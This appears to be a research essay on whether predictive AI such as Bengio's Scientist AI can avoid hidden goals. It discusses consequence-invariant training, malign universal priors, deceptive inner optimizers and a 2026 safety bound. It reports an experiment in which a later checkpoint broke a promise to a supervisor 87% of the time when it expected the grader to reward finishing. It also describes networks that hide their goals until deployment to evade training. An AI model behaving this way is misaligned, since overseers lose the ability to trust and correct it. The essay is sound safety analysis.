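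To separate them, the researchers trained copies of each checkpoint on thousands of invented documents. For example, in one copy's documents, the grader preferred single quotation marks in code and OpenAI's leadership preferred double ones, while the other copy's documents reversed these preferences. If each copy writes code in the style that the grader prefers in its documents, the difference between the copies measures how strongly the model sides with the grader. The experiment resembles the mouse and cheese experiment, except that the researchers changed the model's beliefs about the effects of its actions instead of the effects themselves.

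Averaged over 14 coding tests, later checkpoints sided with the grader more than earlier ones. The increase was clear in some tests but smaller and less certain in others. When the documents set two other authorities, such as users and leadership, against each other, the results changed much less between checkpoints. This makes it unlikely that later checkpoints had simply become better at absorbing documents.

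In another test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, and then could finish its task only by using that tool.

| Checkpoint | Broke its promise when it believed the grader rewarded finishing the task | Broke its promise when it believed the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

Højmark and colleagues count a model as reward-seeking whether it values the grader's approval for its own sake or as a means to something else, and their method doesn't distinguish the two. Either way, the late checkpoint's honesty depended heavily on what it expected to happen to its answer. The experiment covers one training run and mostly coding tasks, but it is direct evidence that, as reinforcement learning continues, a model can start to choose outputs based on how it expects them to be received.

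### Consequence-invariant training

Bengio and colleagues try to exclude this pressure from the training of Scientist AI's Predictor. They require that the training objective, the weight updates and the choice of checkpoint not reward, penalize or rank a Predictor for the consequences of deploying its answers. This applies whether people observe, predict or merely want those consequences. The requirement rules out reinforcement learning on real-world outcomes and choosing the checkpoint that turned out to be most accurate after release. Developers can still choose between checkpoints by their fit to the fixed dataset.

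The Predictor may still learn about consequences. Bengio and colleagues treat a published answer as an intervention, meaning that it is set from outside. The Predictor answers questions of the form "If the system published 0.80, what would be the chance of wet grass?" In the garden, the right answer is 0.70. Training corrects the Predictor if it answers 0.60, but does not reward it for preferring a world in which the system publishes 0.80. An intervention may change the Predictor's beliefs about the future but not about the past, so publishing "rain" is no evidence that it rained last night.

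To protect explanations in particular, Bengio and colleagues also suggest splitting the training loss into one part for explaining past data and another for predicting future consequences. Training would prevent errors in the second part from changing the beliefs that the first part produced, so the network would have no incentive to favor an explanation of last night's weather because of what might follow from it. They haven't shown that this construction meets their formal definition.

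The definition of consequence invariance is based on symmetry. Suppose a counter moves one step left or right along a line each turn. If the Predictor publishes a chance of a step to the right between 25% and 75%, that becomes the true chance. Every forecast in that range is self-fulfilling, so accuracy alone does not determine where the Predictor pushes the counter. Swapping left and right throughout would turn a Predictor that always pushed the counter toward +5 into one that always pushed it toward −5. Consequence invariance requires a Predictor to stay the same under this swap, so neither qualifies.

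A Predictor that pushes the counter toward zero qualifies, because the swap leaves zero unchanged. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge this gap and note that the strength of the protection depends on how many such symmetries the world has. They require only that training treat a network and its mirror image alike, not that every network training passes through have the property, since random errors are nearly always lopsided. They admit that this equal treatment is hard to verify from the outside.

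The software around the Predictor, called the scaffold, chooses which answer to publish. It looks for an answer that the Predictor would still give after accounting for that answer's publication. In the garden that is 0.40. If there are several, as with the bank, the scaffold chooses by explicit rules, such as preferring the answer with the lowest predicted risk of harm. If there are none, it can publish the answer that comes closest. The choice among self-fulfilling answers still affects the world, and a scaffold that chose by expected score would again reward predictability. But anyone can read and change the scaffold's rule, which isn't true of a preference inside the weights.

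Fornasiere and colleagues acknowledge that answering such what-if questions accurately remains an open problem. If the system has only published 0.40, its records don't show what the householder would do after reading 0.80. Bengio and colleagues suggest creating small artificial cases in which forecasts affect outcomes and adding the results to the training data. Whether a network would generalize from these cases to banks and elections is an empirical question.

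### When new data contain the effects of old forecasts

The dataset stays fixed only during a single training run. Bengio and colleagues allow the observed consequences of published answers to be added as ordinary records to a larger dataset for a later run. Each run leaves out the steering term, but the series of runs forms the same loop as in the stock example and could drift in the same way.

Recording what the system published would help a great deal. If the new dataset contains "the system published 0.80, and the grass was wet", the next Predictor can learn how the householder responds to forecasts, instead of attributing the effects of those responses to a change in the weather. This is Byrnes's remedy of telling the network what people did. The proposal allows it because it bars only the answers of the Predictor now in training from causing that Predictor's own data, so earlier published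 answers can count as causes of later events. But many effects leave no record. If a neighbor hears the forecast over the fence and turns on a sprinkler, the data won't show that the neighbor heard it.

Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues (2026), in *Performative Learning Theory*, show that the problem is partly unavoidable. They prove limits on how well a model generalizes when its predictions affect the people in its sample, the wider population or both, and find a trade-off between changing the world and learning from it. In the worst case, people in the sample make the predictions come true while the wider population does the opposite, so a model can look accurate on its sample and still be wrong about everyone else. Retraining on the affected data can improve the generalization guarantees, so excluding such data isn't obviously the right response.

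None of this rewards a Predictor for its influence. That would require someone to compare Predictors by what happened after release, and Bengio and colleagues say that deployment outcomes must not affect how future Predictors are selected. But their formal requirement covers a single training process, and a company makes many decisions between runs. A company that kept the settings of whichever version had the best record with customers would be doing by hand what population-based training did in Krueger's experiments.

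Selection among released versions would be weak if there were few of them. Choosing the best of sixteen provides only four bits of optimization, which is too little to build an elaborate strategy from nothing but enough to favor a version that already exaggerates. An automated process that released thousands of variants, copied the most successful and repeated this every week would provide far more optimization, even if each variant had learned only from stored data.

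## Goals that arrive inside a hypothesis or an inner optimizer

Something with goals could do well in training even if training never rewards influence on the world. A hypothesis that scores well might describe an agent that predicts accurately in order to gain influence. Or the network itself might become an optimizer with its own goal, and rank hypotheses accurately because doing so serves that goal. In both cases, the score would still measure only how good the explanations are.

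### Manipulators in the universal prior

The best-known argument about agents inside hypotheses concerns an idealized reasoner that uses the universal prior, also called the Solomonoff prior. This prior gives a probability to any string of symbols. As Mark Xu (2020) explains in *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*, it covers every program that outputs strings without receiving any input, and it gives shorter programs more weight. In the usual form,

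P(x) = Σ 2^(−length of p), where the sum runs over all programs p whose output begins with x

Program length is measured in bits. To predict the next symbol, the reasoner discards every program that failed to reproduce the data so far, then compares the total weight of the remaining programs that predict each continuation. This is the same as multiplying each program's prior by its likelihood, which is 1 if the program reproduces the data and 0 otherwise.

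In a 2016 blog post, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano argued that this prior may be "malign", meaning that agents with their own aims could control its forecasts. To see how the argument works, suppose a government uses the prior to forecast a weather station's readings and will base a momentous decision on the result.

1. Some short programs simulate whole universes, because simple laws can produce a complicated world if they run for long enough.
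2. In some of these universes, intelligent beings evolve and gain control of much of their surroundings.
3. Some of them realize that reasoners elsewhere may use the universal prior. They also realize that a program that simulates their universe and prints what is at one particular place in it is a hypothesis under that prior.
4. By simulating other simple universes, they find the weather station and its past readings. They write those readings at a place that a short program could pick out, so that program fits the data perfectly.
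5. When the decision approaches, they write whatever reading will lead the government to do what they want.

The competing program simulates our universe and prints the station's readings without altering them. Both programs fit the past equally well, so whichever is shorter controls the forecast. The following figures are invented.

| What the program must specify | Honest program | Manipulators' program |
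|---|---|---|
| Laws of the universe | 300 bits | 300 bits |
| Where to read the output | 200 bits | 50 bits |
| Which of the beings' many outputs is meant for this station | 0 bits | 100 bits |
| Total | 500 bits | 450 bits |

The manipulators' program is 50 bits shorter than the honest one, so it gets about 10^15 times as much weight. It needs few bits to specify where to read the output because the beings can choose a conspicuous place, whereas the station is one unremarkable object in an enormous universe. The beings can also concentrate on instruments that matter to important decisions. Nobody knows the real numbers, and different ones could reverse the result. If the beings had to divide their efforts among 2^200 targets instead of 2^100, their program would be 550 bits long and the honest one would get about 10^15 times as much weight.

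Christiano later acknowledged that the original post was unclear. In the discussion of *Response to what does the universal prior actually look like*, Christiano retold the argument as a story, not meant to be realistic, in which our descendants are the manipulators. They come to believe they live in the imagination of someone thinking about the universal prior.

The government's reasoner has no goal in this example. A householder who concludes that a neighbor is tampering with the thermometer doesn't start to want what the neighbor wants. But the manipulators decide what the reasoner forecasts, so anyone who acts on its forecasts serves their goals.

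### Objections to the argument

Beings in another universe would have nothing to gain from manipulating many uses of the universal prior. For example, they would have little reason to interfere if someone used it to check whether a generator's 64-bit outputs look random.

A more technical objection is that the beings don't know which places in their universe a program would read, or which readers exist. Their guesses can't be better than the prior itself, so they should have no advantage over a program that just describes the station. Christiano replied that the beings could guess at random, but would use a better strategy if they could find one. They can also ignore strings that nobody cares about. An honest program could do the same by specifying "an important string that someone is trying to predict", but it would have to express this in very few bits to compete.

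In *Am I confused about the malign universal prior argument*, the blogger nostalgebraist raised a different doubt, about computability. No program can calculate the universal prior exactly, so beings inside a program have to approximate it. Their approximation contains further simulated beings, who need a cruder approximation, and so on. The outermost forecast is hard to determine without understanding the whole series. A participant in the discussion replied that we can assume competent beings would approximate well, just as we can predict that a strong chess player will win without knowing the moves. If all practical predictors favor fast computations, the argument would need revising.

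In *Changing my mind about Christiano’s malign prior argument*, Cole Wyeth (2025) came to take the argument more seriously because the universal prior doesn't account for the reasoner running on a computer inside the universe it is reasoning about. An adversary could exploit that mistake. Wyeth still had many reservations, and a commenter on the post remained unconvinced because nobody has worked out the argument formally and any machine we could build would only approximate the prior.

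David Matolcsi argues in *"The Solomonoff Prior is Malign" is a special case of a simpler argument* that the universal prior is not essential to the problem. Any reasoner that takes seriously that it may be in a simulation faces a similar problem, because whoever runs the simulation controls what the reasoner will observe next. If Matolcsi is right, replacing the universal prior with another one might not be enough to solve the problem.

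### The cost of a hidden agenda

In the paper that proposed Scientist AI, Bengio and colleagues give two reasons to expect that the posterior will favor theories without hidden agendas. An agenda makes a theory longer, and ten extra bits of "agentic instructions" divide its prior by 1,024. The agenda also makes the theory's predictions worse, because computation used for a takeover plan can't be used to explain the data. They call these two effects a "double penalty", though they say the threat from hidden agendas needs more research.

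The first penalty applies if someone adds an agenda to a theory that had none. In Christiano's argument nobody adds one, because the manipulators and their goals develop from simple laws as the program runs. That program is short but takes an enormous amount of computation, so the penalty on computation is more relevant.

This penalty arises because a network with limited computing power can't work out exactly what a theory implies when the theory takes a lot of computation. The network tends to underestimate how well such a theory fits the data and gives it too little weight. Bengio and colleagues give the example of quantum physics. Its equations are compact and very general, but the calculations become unmanageable for large molecules, so a network would rely on approximate chemical theories instead. A theory that has to simulate billions of years of evolution to predict one thermometer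 reading would incur a far larger penalty than quantum physics.

*Some problems with making induction benign, and approaches to them* mentions an extreme version of the penalty. In a neural network whose layers don't share weights, every step of computation needs its own parameters, so a long simulation also needs a long description. Christiano suggested that such networks are probably benign.

No practical network could simulate a universe to answer a question about a garden, but it might model a person in detail. In *Thoughts on safety in predictive learning*, Byrnes imagines a predictor that models Byrnes as someone who suspects that we live in a simulation and would try to break out of it. In working out what Byrnes would do, the predictor might carry out the operations that let the simulated Byrnes take control of it. Byrnes is mildly optimistic that this can be avoided, because the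 predictor would do only limited computation before the larger AI around it intervened. The larger AI could also learn not to emulate untrusted algorithms step by step.

In their 2026 safety argument, Bengio and colleagues reply that a posterior can contain models of malicious agents without being one. If such a model dominated, people could discover it by querying the Predictor for its explanation of the data. The Predictor would also predict harm from the agent, which would make the surrounding software more likely to withhold answers. This reply works well for a scheming neighbor, whose plans are among the things the Predictor forecasts, but less well for Christiano's manipulators, who also choose what their hypothesis implies about future harm and could make it imply none.

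### Deception without a reward for influence

An inner optimizer is a different danger because the goal belongs to the network, not to an agent the network describes. Suppose the garden network has the goal of making the sprinkler run every night and has learned that training will change it if its answers are poor. It would be deceptively aligned if it ranked rain, sprinkler and snow correctly throughout training, then started to give misleading answers once people relied on it.

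Byrnes and Hubinger discussed this possibility in 2021, in the comments under *Thoughts on safety in predictive learning*. Byrnes had argued there that a proxy for accuracy is only "an imperfect heuristic", and so not dangerous. Hubinger objected that a deceptive network could have almost any goal, including ones unrelated to accuracy. It also wouldn't need to tamper with the hardware, because it could protect its goal during training by giving good answers.

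Byrnes replied that training encourages a behavior if doing a little of it improves the score and doing more improves it further. When a robot learns from rewards, even crude planning helps, so gradient descent can gradually turn a poor planner into a good one, and perhaps into a deceptive one. But a purely predictive network, he argued, gains nothing by starting to consider its effects on the outside world. Byrnes accepted that a fully formed deceptive network would score well if it appeared, but doubted that training would build one.

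Hubinger answered that training might still find a network that has a long-term goal and understands its situation, because such a network is simple. Gradient descent favors some networks over others that perform equally well, and many researchers think it favors simple ones. This kind of network can work out for itself that it should perform well, so training doesn't have to build in the intended goal separately. A huge number of different long-term goals would lead the network to the same conclusion.

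Byrnes found this plausible for robots, because a robot that can't plan performs badly however simple it is. But in prediction, a network that doesn't plan for the real world could do just as well as a deceptive one, and Byrnes expected it to be simpler. Byrnes anticipated the objection that planning might not add any complexity, because it comes naturally with abilities that a good predictor needs anyway, such as building models and searching over strategies. Hubinger confirmed, "that's basically my objection". Byrnes was inclined to disagree with it but wasn't very certain.

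A rough calculation clarifies the disagreement. Suppose the probability that training finds a network halves with each extra bit needed to describe it. The honest and the deceptive network both need a model of the world and a way to search it. The honest one also needs c bits for a rule such as "report what scores best". The deceptive one needs p bits to apply its search to plans for the real world, and g bits to specify a goal. If all 2^g possible goals lead to deception, their number exactly offsets the g bits needed to specify each one. Together, the deceptive networks are then 2^(c − p) times as likely as the honest one.

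If c is 5 and p is 20, the honest network is about 33,000 times as likely as the deceptive one. If planning adds nothing, so that p is 0, the deceptive network is 32 times as likely. The many possible goals therefore support Hubinger's case, but they don't settle it without an estimate of p.

For a predictor, c is probably small. A deceptive network still has to determine whether rain or snow is more probable, so it needs a good criterion for ranking hypotheses as much as an honest one does. It can leave out only the instruction to report the result. A robot's intended goal may be much more complicated, in which case a deceptive robot would save more by leaving it out.

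Some evidence also suggests that p is not always large. Leela's chess network learned to look ahead by training only on prediction, although its targets were the results of a search over moves. A network that predicts human writing likewise has to model people who plan. But modeling a planner is different from planning one's own answers, and Byrnes's argument depends only on the latter requiring something extra.

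The calculation also treats gradient descent as if it drew networks at random, with probabilities set by their length. *How likely are malign priors over objectives* discusses the underlying difficulty: when several networks behave identically in training, the one that results depends on the training process's inductive biases, and researchers don't understand those biases well.

### Complexity against running time

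A program that works out a model of the world when it needs one can be much shorter than the finished model, just as a program that searches for moves can be shorter than a list of them. Many such programs would work, each with a different goal, so a penalty on complexity favors these inner optimizers. A penalty on running time instead favors the stored model, because it doesn't have to be worked out first.

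Suppose a stored model takes up a million bits and answers a question in a thousand steps, while an optimizer takes up ten thousand bits and needs a million steps. If only length counts, the optimizer is a hundred times better. If each step counts as much as one bit, the totals are 1,001,000 for the stored model and 1,010,000 for the optimizer, so the stored model is slightly better. A designer who penalized complexity to keep a network simple and safe might encourage an inner optimizer by mistake.

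Gradient descent makes whatever small change helps most at the moment, so it begins with shallow rules that bring quick improvements. These early rules may deepen as the network's model of the world improves, or they may take up so much of the available improvement that nothing more sophisticated develops. An inner optimizer has less information than the training procedure, because it gets only the current case and whatever the weights already contain. But it might find a faster model than gradient descent would, and a penalty on running time would then favor the inner optimizer.

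The penalty that Bengio and colleagues expect for computation spent on a takeover plan applies here too, but it discourages only computation during training. A deceptive network could postpone most of its planning until deployment, and during training it would need only a little computation to check whether it had been deployed. The weights that make later planning possible would still use some of the network's capacity, unless the network already used them for prediction. So this argument, like the one about simplicity, depends on how much of the machinery for planning a good predictor already has.

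### The 2026 bound

To avoid having to settle how inner optimizers arise, Bengio and colleagues bound the probability that training produces a dangerous Predictor of any kind. Developers first choose a harmful event H, such as the system escaping human oversight. A guardrail in the surrounding software then withholds risky answers, relying on the Predictor's own estimate of how much more likely each answer would make H. To cause H, a Predictor therefore generally has to underestimate the danger repeatedly.

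They measure the risk in log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is the probability of H. A Predictor is dangerous if releasing its answers through the guardrail raises the log-odds of H by more than a threshold, A_safe, compared with never answering. If A_safe is 0.7, the threshold is roughly a doubling of a small risk. These probabilities come from the correct posterior, not from the Predictor being examined.

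Next, they sort all possible Predictors into narrow bands according to their training loss. Theorem 5.26 in their paper states that, at every step of training,

probability of a dangerous Predictor ≤ C_bad × R_shell

R_shell is the largest fraction of dangerous Predictors in any loss band before training, when the networks' weights are random. C_bad is a limit on how much training can multiply the dangerous fraction within a band. If at most one Predictor in a million is dangerous in every band before training, and training raises that fraction at most a hundredfold, then the probability of a dangerous Predictor after training is at most one in ten thousand. This holds even if training moves a network from one band to another, because the limit applies in every band.

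The proof takes only a few lines. Most of the safety argument is in the assumptions that make the two factors small and the result meaningful.

| Assumption | What it contributes | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Training can't multiply the dangerous fraction in a band by more than C_bad, or reach networks that had no chance of occurring at the start | The theorem itself | Training favors a simple network that happens to be dangerous |
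| Causing H takes many coordinated errors | A small R_shell | One mechanism produces all the errors |
| Training is consequence-invariant | A reason to expect a small C_bad | Developers choose versions by their results after release |
| The correct posterior is safe behind the guardrail | A safe target for training | Many answers that are acceptable individually add up to a large risk |
| The prior and the dataset are neutral | A target that doesn't itself favor H | Manipulators control the leading hypothesis |

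The last two rows show why the theorem doesn't answer Christiano's argument. The theorem limits how often training produces a Predictor that is dangerous as measured against the correct posterior. If manipulators controlled that posterior, a Predictor that matched it could count as safe. Bengio and colleagues suggest that mechanisms capable of a difficult harmful plan make up only a small part of a broad prior, but they offer this as a premise.

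### Fifty errors or one goal

Bengio and colleagues argue that R_shell is small because serious harm requires many specific errors. In their example, the Predictor is the guardrail for a mental-health chatbot, and H is severe harm to 100 initially healthy users. If severely harming each user takes 100 misjudged replies, 1% of Predictors make any given error, and the errors are independent, then a fraction 10^−20,000 of Predictors would make all 10,000 errors. Bengio and colleagues call this calculation a heuristic and note that the theorem doesn't assume independence.

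*Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK* (Bengio, 2025) made the same point with the board game Go. If one move in a hundred is good enough and a game takes about 100 moves, random play finds a winning sequence with probability of about 10^−200. Bengio concluded that predictors with elaborate goals occupy an exponentially small part of the space of predictors.

A smaller example shows how much the probability of H depends on whether the errors are independent. Suppose H requires 50 errors, each with a probability of 0.1. If they are independent, the probability of all 50 is 10^−50. Now suppose that one network in a million has a goal that leads it to make all of them. This common cause raises the probability to at least 10^−6, which is 10^44 times higher.

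The Go example has the same weakness. Random moves almost never win, but a program that searches for good moves finds one after another without needing separate luck for each. A deceptive network would search for misleading answers in the same way.

An appendix to the 2026 paper gives a more detailed version of the bound. In a loss band B, the probability of a dangerous Predictor is at most

exp[ K_B(t) + K_B^μ + log N_H(B) − d_B Ψ_B ]

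The last term represents the rarity of dangerous patterns. In it, d_B is the effective number of ways Predictors in the band can differ, and Ψ_B measures how quickly dangerous patterns become rarer as d_B grows. The other terms offset this rarity. N_H(B) is the number of error patterns that could cause H, K_B^μ measures how far random initialization already favors them, and K_B(t) measures how far training could favor them through features such as gradients.

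In the simplest case, a Predictor's errors point in a random direction in a space with d_B dimensions, m of which matter for H. On average, a share m/d_B of the squared error falls on those m dimensions. If m is 50 and d_B is a million, that share is 0.005%, and the probability that it reaches even 0.1% is less than 10^−444. Dangerous patterns are therefore extremely rare in high dimensions, provided that errors are equally likely to point in any direction. Bengio and colleagues concede that these patterns may no longer be rare if the dangerous errors lie in directions that the loss hardly penalizes and that many networks share.

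They argue that it doesn't matter whether the errors come from an inner optimizer or an ordinary failure of approximation, because H requires the same rare pattern either way. Training provides no signal toward this pattern, so it could favor dangerous Predictors only through an accidental correlation with something else. They also argue that an inner optimizer would either be visible in the explanations that people can inspect or have to keep making coordinated errors, which would raise its loss.

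The increase in loss could be tiny, however. If the critical questions made up a millionth of the training weight and each error added 5 to the loss, the average loss would rise by only 0.000005. Bengio and colleagues require training to give substantial weight to questions about harm, but there are very many such questions, and the critical ones might be a small fraction of them. They also point out that the Predictor keeps no memory between questions, which rules out plans that rely on notes from earlier answers. But a goal in the weights would be present for every question, and could coordinate the answers without memory.

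The bound covers inner optimizers, since a dangerous one counts toward R_shell and C_bad like any other dangerous Predictor, but it doesn't show that dangerous ones are rare. In a low-loss band, R_shell depends on what fraction of the random networks that predict very well would be dangerous. If simple networks are common in that group, this is almost the same question that Byrnes and Hubinger were discussing. Hubinger's claim that deception is simple amounts to a claim that R_shell or C_bad may be large. Consequence-invariant training doesn't rule this out, because a preference for simple networks doesn't depend on what happens after release. The argument for a small bound therefore assumes much of what Hubinger disputes.

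Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that the small size of R_shell is a conjecture that nobody has established for a specific scenario. They also accept that a network might have beliefs it can't express in words, and that an optimizer hidden in the weights could in principle give coherent explanations while steering the answers that matter most for safety. Neither factor can be calculated directly.

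They propose to test the conjecture by training many networks and searching for dangerous ones within narrow bands of loss. Finding many would refute the conjecture. Finding none would prove little, because even a sample of a billion networks would probably contain no dangerous ones whether the true fraction was 10^−12 or 10^−50.

For readers who doubt the condition on C_bad, they offer a weaker result that doesn't need it. As the Predictor approaches the correct posterior, its behavior behind the guardrail approaches that of the posterior, and is safe if the posterior is. If the two matched perfectly, an inner optimizer could not mislead anyone. Real training stops before that point, and the result doesn't specify how close the Predictor must get to be safe.
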